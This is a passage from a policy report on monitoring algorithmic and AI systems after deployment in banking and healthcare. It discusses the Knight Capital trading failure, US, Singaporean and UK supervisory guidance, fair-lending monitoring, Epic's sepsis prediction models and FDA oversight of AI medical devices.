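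On 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders with the old code. It kept sending out smaller orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. This left it with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. Getting out of them cost Knight over $460 million.

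Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened, in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the limit wasn't connected to the router, so orders continued to go out after the position exceeded it. The risk-monitoring screen produced no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

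Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average pace, a $2 million limit that blocked further orders would have stopped the router in about a second. An alert within five seconds would have helped less, because someone would still have had to act on it. If staff had taken five minutes to shut the router down and losses had grown evenly, Knight would have lost about $50 million.

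Knight had reviewed its controls before the failure, but it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

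SMARS was ordinary software, and people caused the fault. But the missing controls would work just as well on a machine-learning model or an agent, because a limit on orders doesn't depend on how the system chose them. Banks can apply the same idea to payment agents by capping their spending.

### Why trading is unusually easy to monitor

A trading firm can measure the most obvious harm immediately by comparing how many shares its customers ordered with how many it has traded. If 212 orders produce 4 million trades, the firm can tell that something is wrong without a theory of ethics. The firm also bears much of the loss, so it has a reason to pay for monitoring even without a regulator.

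A firm can usually stop trading at little cost. If it pauses for ten minutes, it loses some profit and can start again when it has found the fault. But cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse completed trades, which caused Knight Capital's losses, and a large firm that suddenly withdraws can leave other investors with worse prices. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down without causing disorder.

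The Knight case is good evidence that missing limits can be disastrous, but a single failure can't show how often such limits prevent failures. It also shows little about subtler harms, such as an algorithm that slightly worsens the prices small investors get.

Real-time monitoring is harder to apply to lending than to trading. Defaults show up late, and rejected applicants bear most of the harm from a wrongful refusal. Pausing the model can also hurt people if it delays everyone's loans, so a five-second alarm on a lending model would mostly be useful for detecting broken data.

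### Bank models under SR 11-7 and SR 26-2

For fifteen years the main US document on monitoring bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, the regulator of national banks) issued in April 2011. It described model risk management, which means listing a bank's models, testing them, having independent experts challenge them and checking them in use. Under SR 11-7, banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year, and more often if necessary.

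The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Fed issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It keeps two kinds of check from SR 11-7 that matter once a model is in use:

- *Ongoing monitoring* examines whether a model still performs as expected when the bank's products, customers or markets change.
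- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what actually happened, such as predicted defaults with real ones.

If results stay outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The same checks apply to models that a bank buys, even if the vendor won't reveal the code. SR 26-2 also keeps "effective challenge", which is review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed.

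The guidance no longer sets a yearly minimum, and the frequency and scope of monitoring reports now depend on the kind of model, the availability of new data and how much the model matters to the bank. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may be relevant to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models.

There is a good case for letting each bank decide how often to review its models. A model that forecasts next year's deposits doesn't need daily checks, and a yearly review is far too slow for one that blocks card payments. A single minimum can also lead banks to review every model once a year, regardless of its risk. But a bank that wants to save money can now choose a long interval and argue that the model isn't important enough for a shorter one.

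SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and a bank won't receive supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. However, according to a footnote, regulators can still act over violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model ...".

This exception probably protects banks better than it protects applicants. Suppose two banks never check their credit models. One model approves too many people who default, and the losses threaten the bank, so an examiner could call this unsafe. The other model rejects good borrowers from one ethnic group, and the bank stays profitable. The examiner would find it harder to call that unsafe and would have to rely on fair-lending law. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, which makes the second problem easy to overlook.

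According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for bank examiners to issue and escalate criticism. The senator is concerned that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

Another footnote excludes generative AI and agents from SR 26-2 because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank is supposed to choose suitable controls for them through its own risk management. An American Banker contributor objects in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that this leaves bankers to work out the risks of agents for themselves.

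Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe detailed tests, but it is also a reason to monitor closely, because last year's results are a weaker guide to this year's system. As of April 2026, banks had federal guidance on monitoring a conventional credit score but no equivalent guidance for an agent that sends payments. The agencies also promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, but collecting comments wouldn't by itself give banks a standard for monitoring.

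### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading, because the framework doesn't assume that banks have systems more intelligent than people. An executive order had introduced "Super Intelligence", or SI, as a new name for what US law calls artificial intelligence. The OCC uses the term in that sense, adding a reference to the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so a chatbot that explains card fees counts as SI.

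It has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. Two of the components, human review and cybersecurity, belong to more than one pillar.

| Pillar | What an examiner would consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions | Human review and supervision; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
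| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Governance; human review and supervision; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation; vendor risk; internal audit |

Controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, while the system's technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

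*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the framework's component on performance monitoring. A bank may set its metrics, thresholds and reporting according to the consequences of failure, the system's autonomy, how much the system's results normally vary and how fast it changes. Monitoring may include real-time observation and may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

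Average performance can hide such events. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 payment disputes a day and gets 99.9% of them right. It still makes ten mistakes a day. If nine are spelling errors in letters and the tenth sends a customer's savings to a thief, the bank needs a separate alarm for large payments to new accounts rather than a better overall accuracy figure.

This component comes closer to real-time monitoring than anything in SR 26-2. But it sets no figures comparable to the five seconds in RTS 6, and it describes what a bank "may" do. The framework is a resource for examiners and sets no expectations for banks, which don't have to use it to assess themselves. Examiners aren't supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

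It could still change what banks do. Morrison Foerster point out that it shows what OCC examiners may consider, and a bank that expects to be asked about its thresholds has a reason to set some. The effect will depend on whether examiners ask and what they do when a bank has no answer.

### The state examiners' playbook

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors had released its own guide for examiners seven weeks earlier, on 16 September 2026. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The states' share of lending is smaller, because most of the very largest banks are national banks supervised by the OCC.

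The playbook has two advantages over SR 26-2. It covers generative AI, as PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes. It is also for use at state-licensed financial companies that aren't banks, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. These include many mortgage companies and online lenders.

By November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported that state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and setting clearer expectations for how banks document its use. An examiner can learn from documents that nobody owns a model or that it was last tested two years ago, but documents are less useful for finding a fault the bank hasn't measured. To tell whether a model has drifted, an examiner needs its monthly readings, preferably with a record of the alarms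 and how staff responded.

People disagree about whether the existing powers are enough. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, thinks examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure AI systems operate safely (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026). State attorneys general want Congress to go further, and warned in September that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their request with a year in which federal agencies kept AI agents out of their guidance.

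Harker's view is more convincing for large banks than for small lenders that buy agents from vendors. Large banks have had model-review teams since SR 11-7 and could extend those teams' work to agents. But an agent can make a great many payments between an examiner's periodic visits, so a bank still needs limits that work during that time.

### What fair-lending law gives a monitor to work with

Anti-discrimination law gives US banks a stronger reason to monitor fairness than guidance on model risk does. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status and age, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules under the act. The Fair Housing Act adds protections for home loans.

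Discrimination can take two legal forms. *Disparate treatment* means treating people worse because of the group they belong to, such as by setting a higher cut-off for women. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking rule that hurts one group more, when the lender lacks a sufficient business reason for it or a less harmful rule would work just as well. Comparing approval rates is mainly a way to find disparate impact, since a bank can have a wide gap between groups that nobody intended.

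The federal government has been moving away from disparate impact. An executive order in April 2025 required agencies to stop prioritizing its enforcement. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending Regulation B so that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would no longer support disparate-impact claims. Lenders should check which version of the regulation is in force before relying on either.

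Such a change would weaken the legal reason for tracking approval ratios but wouldn't remove it. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. A large unexplained gap can also be a clue to disparate treatment, such as a model input that somebody chose because it stands in for race.

States can act as well. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, after alleging that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One disputed input, the average default rate at the applicant's college, allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to introduce testing and oversight. *Artificial Intelligence Models in Financial Services* (2025), an article by lawyers at Orrick, describes a patchwork of new state laws and guidance on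 algorithmic bias, so a national lender may find it simplest to test everywhere.

Regulation B also makes monitoring harder. It generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex on applications for loans other than mortgages, so that they can't use the answers. Mortgage lenders have to collect and report this information. A bank can therefore compare groups of mortgage applicants using the race and sex they reported, but for personal loans it usually has to infer these from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

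Regulation B also generally requires a lender that refuses an application to notify the applicant within 30 days and give the main reasons, or explain how to get them. The bank can count these reasons every day and look for sudden changes. If "insufficient income" normally accounts for 20% of refusals but jumps to 60% on a Monday, the operator should check whether the income data are still arriving, because applicants' incomes probably didn't fall over the weekend. However, the counts are only as reliable as the method that picks the reasons, and a complex model may not have one obvious reason for each refusal.

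### Outside monitoring at Upstart

Upstart, a US company whose model helps banks decide on personal loans, is the best-documented case of outsiders examining a lending model's fairness over several years. The model used information about education as well as ordinary credit data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, compared loan offers to hypothetical applicants who were similar except for the college they had attended. Applicants from some colleges with mainly Black or Hispanic students got worse offers. Upstart disputed the method.

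Upstart then agreed with the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. Since Upstart didn't have data on applicants' race, the firm had to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

The monitor found a gap in approvals between Black and white applicants that was large enough to matter in practice. It then looked for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a version of the model that would narrow the gap and still predict defaults well enough for the business. The two sides couldn't agree on how to decide whether a model's predictions were good enough, and they still disagreed when the final report came out.

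Suppose a new version of a lending model raises group B's approval rate from 45% to 49%, while the estimated default rate among approved borrowers rises from 2.0% to 2.1%. Each default estimate could be wrong by 0.2 percentage points. The monitor can argue that the data don't show a real loss of accuracy. The lender can reply that the best estimate is still a loss, and that an extra default for every thousand loans costs money. More data would reduce the uncertainty, but they wouldn't determine how much money the lender should give up to narrow the gap in approval rates.

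A lender could avoid part of this argument by setting the acceptable trade-off beforehand. It might promise to adopt any version that closes at least a quarter of the gap and raises expected defaults by no more than 0.1 points. People could still object to the figures, but nobody could choose them to suit a result they had already seen.

The monitorship showed that outsiders can examine a commercial model in detail and publish much of what they find. But it was voluntary, and with four reports in three years, it was more like a series of audits than monitoring. To protect someone who applies for a loan on the day a new version goes wrong, Upstart and its partner banks would need to run similar tests themselves, much more often.

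### Singapore's route from principles to supervision

Singapore is a useful test of whether principles can turn into monitoring, because one regulator has been responsible for every step. In November 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published fourteen principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). Two of them concern systems in use. Under these, firms should regularly review their data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintended bias, and review decisions to check that models behave as intended.

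This was more specific than most ethics guidance of the time because it at least called for continued checks by firms after launch. But the principles were voluntary and named no metrics, and "regularly" could mean every day or every three years.

MAS announced the Veritas project a year later to help firms apply FEAT. A group of banks, insurers and technology companies developed assessment methods, starting with fairness in credit scoring and customer marketing. In 2022 the project released free software for calculating fairness metrics, and an expanded version in 2023 also covered ethics, accountability and transparency. Veritas gave banks formulas and a procedure for choosing among them, which FEAT had lacked. Banks didn't have to use them, and a bank that did could run the toolkit once before launch and never again.

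In 2024 MAS reviewed how banks managed AI models, and in December it published the good practices it found, including monitoring after deployment. These gave other firms concrete examples, but MAS again did not require firms to follow them.

The largest step came in November 2025, when MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate every use by impact, complexity and how much the institution relied on it. It would then apply controls, including monitoring, in proportion to that rating throughout the system's life. The proposal covers generative AI and agents, and would give institutions twelve months to adapt once MAS issues the final guidelines.

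| Step | What it added to monitoring | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| FEAT principles, 2018 | Regular review of models and decisions | Metrics, frequency and thresholds |
| Veritas, 2019–2023 | Fairness metrics and software | Whether and how often to use them |
| Review of banks' practice, 2024 | Examples from working banks | Whether other firms should copy them |
| Proposed guidelines, 2025 | Monitoring as part of supervision, for all financial institutions | Exact thresholds and intervals |

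Like SR 26-2, MAS guidelines aren't legally binding. However, MAS can consider a firm's observance of them when assessing the firm's risk, whereas US regulators have said they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. A Singaporean bank therefore has more reason to monitor, even though neither country specifies how often to do so.

Singapore took seven years to move from "regularly review" to proposed guidelines with supervisory weight. Veritas probably did the most to make fairness measurable, while the guidelines should be the strongest push for firms to keep measuring it. None of these steps created a duty as exact as the five-second alert in RTS 6. An exact interval may not be worth setting for fairness in lending, because a small bank needs longer than a large one to collect enough applications to measure it.

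### The UK

UK supervisors have mostly applied general rules to AI. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has had principles for model risk management in force since May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, and they include monitoring of models in use. Like their American counterparts, they mainly protect the bank's safety.

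The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to monitor the outcomes their retail customers get and identify whether some groups do worse than others. A firm's board must review the results at least once a year. The duty applies whether a person, a spreadsheet or an AI agent made the decision, so it covers a bank's chatbot even if the bank doesn't class it as a "model".

The Consumer Duty comes closer than SR 26-2 to addressing the harms that ethics principles are about. For example, older customers might give up on a bank's chatbot before they get help even if its answers are accurate, and a test of those answers would miss this. However, the FCA lets firms choose most of the metrics and how often to calculate them. A yearly report to the board would reveal a lasting problem with the chatbot, but only after many customers had given up.

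## Healthcare: clinical models, medical devices and hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

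| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all hospitalisations. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% of patients overall, so an alert less than doubled the odds. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

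Doctors had already spotted most of the 843 patients the model caught. Only 183 of them hadn't received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations the model flagged.

Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the 183 patients were exactly the ones the model was meant for.

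The last point is fair, since an alert is most useful when nobody else has noticed the problem. The argument about the cut-off is weaker. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it was already missing. Changing the cut-off also can't improve the AUC, which is calculated across all possible cut-offs.

The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a Michigan researcher who said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A hospital that used Epic's definition in its monitoring might also have seen good results.

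### What monitoring would have shown

A drift alarm might never have gone off at Michigan, because it detects a decline in performance, and a model that is poor from the first day may not get worse. The hospital also needed a minimum standard, such as catching half of all sepsis cases.

Michigan could have checked that standard by running the model silently for one month and then confirming the diagnoses. It had about 240 hospitalisations with sepsis a month, enough to measure the share the model caught to within about six percentage points. The check would have shown that the model caught roughly a third of cases.

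Drift became a problem later, when a 43% rise in alerts early in the pandemic led Michigan to pause them, according to *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). By then, several hospitals could have compared their results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so good results at one hospital were a poor guide to how the model would perform at another.

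Even an inaccurate model can help if the right person gets the alert. At MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the first version in the emergency department, with alerts going to a pharmacist as well as the doctors and nurses. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial covered a single department with a pharmacist ready to act, so the result may not apply to a busy ward, but it gives hospitals a reason to track time to treatment alongside accuracy.

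### The second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a new type of model that each hospital trains on its own records and that replaces the old definition of sepsis with a clinical one.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the cut-off at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

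| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. Version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

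The cut-offs differ so much that copying one from another hospital could be dangerous. A cut-off of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a similar hospital that used MetroHealth's cut-off of 35 would miss many more. The researchers suggest that the score performed worse at Michigan and Oregon partly because they are specialist centres with sicker patients, who often develop sepsis after admission, when it is harder to predict.

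On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and so left out patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases (last row of the table), so catching 60% of those means catching about 42% of all cases. A warning would have come late for many of the excluded patients anyway, but a hospital board should know which patients the 60% figure leaves out.

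False alarms remain a problem, since staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The hospitals could silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make each one more reliable. The study did not test whether version 2 saves lives. Doctors were already acting on its alerts and may have responded by ordering the tests and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

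Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. That was four years after the Michigan results came out, so publishing a bad result evidently doesn't get a model switched off quickly.

### Fairness can drift as well

At the four health systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues found no sign that version 2 worked much better or worse for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity, beyond what different rates of sepsis would explain, but they checked only once, soon after launch.

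Davis and colleagues studied records of 1.7 million operations on US military veterans. They built three models on the 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then compared the models' results for Black and white patients and for women and men in each quarter from 2014 to 2023. They also ran a second copy of each model, which software recalibrated whenever its predicted risks stopped matching outcomes across all patients. The mortality model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

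The pneumonia model was initially slightly more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. It then lost accuracy for both groups, but faster for Black patients, and a gap opened between them. Updating the model improved its accuracy for both groups but left the gap in place. An operator who monitored only the overall figures would have seen the improvement and missed the gap.

Differences between women and men were harder to interpret. In the original pneumonia model, the gap in calibration between the sexes narrowed over the years because the predictions got worse for men. Updating helped men more than women, so the updated model had a larger gap than the original one in later years. A bank or hospital that tracks only the difference between two groups can't tell whether it shrank because one group's results improved or because the other's got worse, so it should plot each group's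 own results too.

Accuracy was misleading. Initially, all three models were 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, because complications are rarer among women and a model can often be right by predicting none. But among patients who developed pneumonia, the model was about 18 percentage points less likely to have flagged women than men, which probably matters more to a patient than overall accuracy.

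Davis and colleagues call their work exploratory, and the models were research versions that no surgeon was using. They tested many trends, so some could be due to chance, although they used a stricter threshold for statistical significance than usual. The study shows that fairness can change after launch and that routine updating doesn't reliably fix it, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

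It also shows how much data it takes to detect a change. Only 9% of the operations after 2013 were on women, or about 3,700 a quarter nationwide, and fewer than 90 of those women would have developed pneumonia. If the national veterans' system has that few cases, a single hospital would have far too few to detect a change in one quarter. There is also no agreed response once a change is clear. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists the question of when a change in fairness should pause a tool among its gaps.

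### What the FDA checks before sale

Some clinical AI counts as a medical device, which a company needs the FDA's permission to sell. The agency had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*. Many analyse scans or check for abnormal heart rhythms.

More than 96% of AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, according to American Hospital Association figures in 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment managers. The company has to show that its product is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. It usually doesn't have to run a clinical trial, and can test the software on stored scans with known answers. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

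Such a test has the usual limits of testing before release. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) point out in *FDA Oversight* that the FDA built its system for devices that don't change after sale.

The FDA's main adaptation to software that changes is the *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave the agency clear authority to approve these plans in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI two years later. A plan describes the changes the company wants to be able to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the risks.

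Suppose a company sells software that flags possible brain bleeds on CT scans. The company's plan might let it retrain the model on images from new scanners and release the new version without another application, as long as that version still catches at least 90% of the bleeds in a fixed test set.

This removes an incentive to put off fixing a model that is getting worse, which a company may do if it needs new permission for every update. But the plan covers changes the company makes to the model. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the unchanged model starts to miss bleeds, the plan helps only if somebody notices the errors.

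In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, encouraging companies to plan for monitoring them after sale. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Why injury reports and recalls miss gradual decline

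Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports of problems. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, normally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but reporting malfunctions is voluntary for them.

Incident reporting works for a pump that stops, but it can miss a gradual decline in software. Suppose the brain-bleed software sees 1,000 scans with bleeds in a year, and the share it detects falls from 92% to 87%. It now misses 50 more bleeds than before. Radiologists find most of them on the same scans, so nobody is hurt or files a report. The rest look just like the 80 misses a year that everyone accepted when the software was working properly. No single scan reveals the decline, though it might count as a malfunction if somebody measured it.

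In its December 2025 *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association complained that the FDA's reporting categories cover only malfunctions, injuries and deaths. A model that has become a little worse for everyone doesn't fit any of them well.

Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins and colleagues studied the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls, affecting 60 of the devices. The most common reason for a recall was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults were there from the start.

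Dai said the "vast majority" of the recalled devices hadn't gone through clinical trials, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). On its own, this is weak evidence that trials prevent recalls, because most AI devices that weren't recalled hadn't gone through trials either. Publicly traded companies made about half of the AI devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, or they may have more customers, who find more faults. A lack of recalls may mean that a device is excellent or that nobody has checked it.

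Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on the market. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, notes that the agency considers this authority limited and has said it lacks the resources to use it much more widely. The institute proposes focusing surveillance on devices whose output has already raised concerns. That would save money, but it depends on someone first collecting the evidence that raises those concerns.

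The alternative is active surveillance, in which the regulator searches health data for problems without waiting for reports. GAO's *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024) describes the FDA's early work on such a system for devices of all kinds.

### Who should watch devices after sale

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) explains that the agency sought ways to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance over time. The comment period closed on 1 December.

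AdvaMed, the largest US trade association for device makers, and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association both answered that the existing rules were enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the second group's list of what every manufacturer must already do under the FDA's quality rules: monitor feedback, handle complaints, deal with products that don't meet their specifications, and use what it learns after sale to make improvements.

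A company that took those duties seriously could ask its customers for monthly error rates and treat a decline as a product fault, without any new rule. But a company can also comply by waiting for complaints, and a gradual decline produces few. Because the quality rules cover pumps and pacemakers as well as software, they don't specify which metric to calculate or how large a drop should count as a fault.

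The American Hospital Association asked the FDA for standards on measuring AI devices after deployment. The standards would be stricter for riskier devices and aimed at manufacturers. Hospitals have a financial interest in this request because they wouldn't have to pay for the checks that manufacturers perform. But small hospitals do lack the staff and cases to do this testing alone.

The two sides are closer than they sound. The hospitals also warned against building a completely new regulatory structure, and wanted any new standards to fit into existing ones. What they disagree about is whether the FDA should spell out the monitoring that a manufacturer owes its customers. On the evidence from sepsis models the hospitals are right about that, because vague duties left each hospital to find out for itself. (The first Epic model wasn't an authorised device, so the device rules didn't get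 a chance to prevent this.)

The science of monitoring clinical AI is not yet mature. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found that a third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. It found one guideline, which offered little help on metrics or statistics.

### The FDA's research and the ECRI contract

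The FDA is doing some of this research itself. FDA scientists have three projects on monitoring AI devices:

- detecting inputs unlike anything the model saw during development, such as a child's scan sent to a model built on adults;
- watching for data drift and changes in performance before they cause harm;
- *federated evaluation*, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients and shares only the results.

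Federated evaluation would let small hospitals pool their counts of missed bleeds without sharing any scans. They would first have to agree on what counts as a bleed, which is harder than it sounds, as the argument over sepsis shows.

The FDA has also started a research partnership on testing devices before and after deployment, announced in the University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Another part of the US health department funds PRECISE-AI, a programme to develop tools that monitor and maintain clinical AI. The programme starts from the premise that users struggle to do both with current techniques, according to Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools*.

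The most practical step so far is a contract with ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical products. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, discussed the contract at a conference in Las Vegas on 18 November 2026, and ECRI (2026) formally announced it on 3 December. According to *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026), ECRI will help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in the places where clinicians use them, and is looking for US hospitals to help build it.

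Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that the plan includes an advisory group of hospitals, with recruitment until March 2027, followed by an analysis of 12 months of data, public dashboards and independent reports. Yesil describes this as a nationwide system that will monitor AI in real time. A dashboard built from a year's data would be useful for choosing a product, but it couldn't catch a wrong result before it reached a doctor.

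ECRI's project needs to include small hospitals as well as famous ones, or it will measure devices only where they probably work best. It also needs common definitions of the outcomes. Somebody has to decide what happens when a device performs badly, since ECRI can publish a result but cannot take a product off the market.

ECRI also runs a network for reporting problems with medical devices, which it has extended to AI. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* reports on an ECRI survey of 124 people responsible for safety, quality, risk or compliance. Nearly a third had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong, and 9% said an error had reached a patient or affected care. These are opinions from a small group, and 9% is only about 11 people, but the respondents knew of errors that a regulator might never hear about.

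### Clinical software outside the device rules

A lot of software that affects patients isn't legally a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds, including software for hospital administration, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, and some tools that advise doctors. An advisory tool can qualify for the exclusion if, among other conditions, the doctor can see the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Tools that draft clinical notes have mostly stayed outside the device rules too.

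The line between AI tools that have FDA authorisation and those that don't isn't always where a patient would expect it. In April 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which its developer described as the first authorised AI tool for sepsis. By then, hundreds of hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis model for years.

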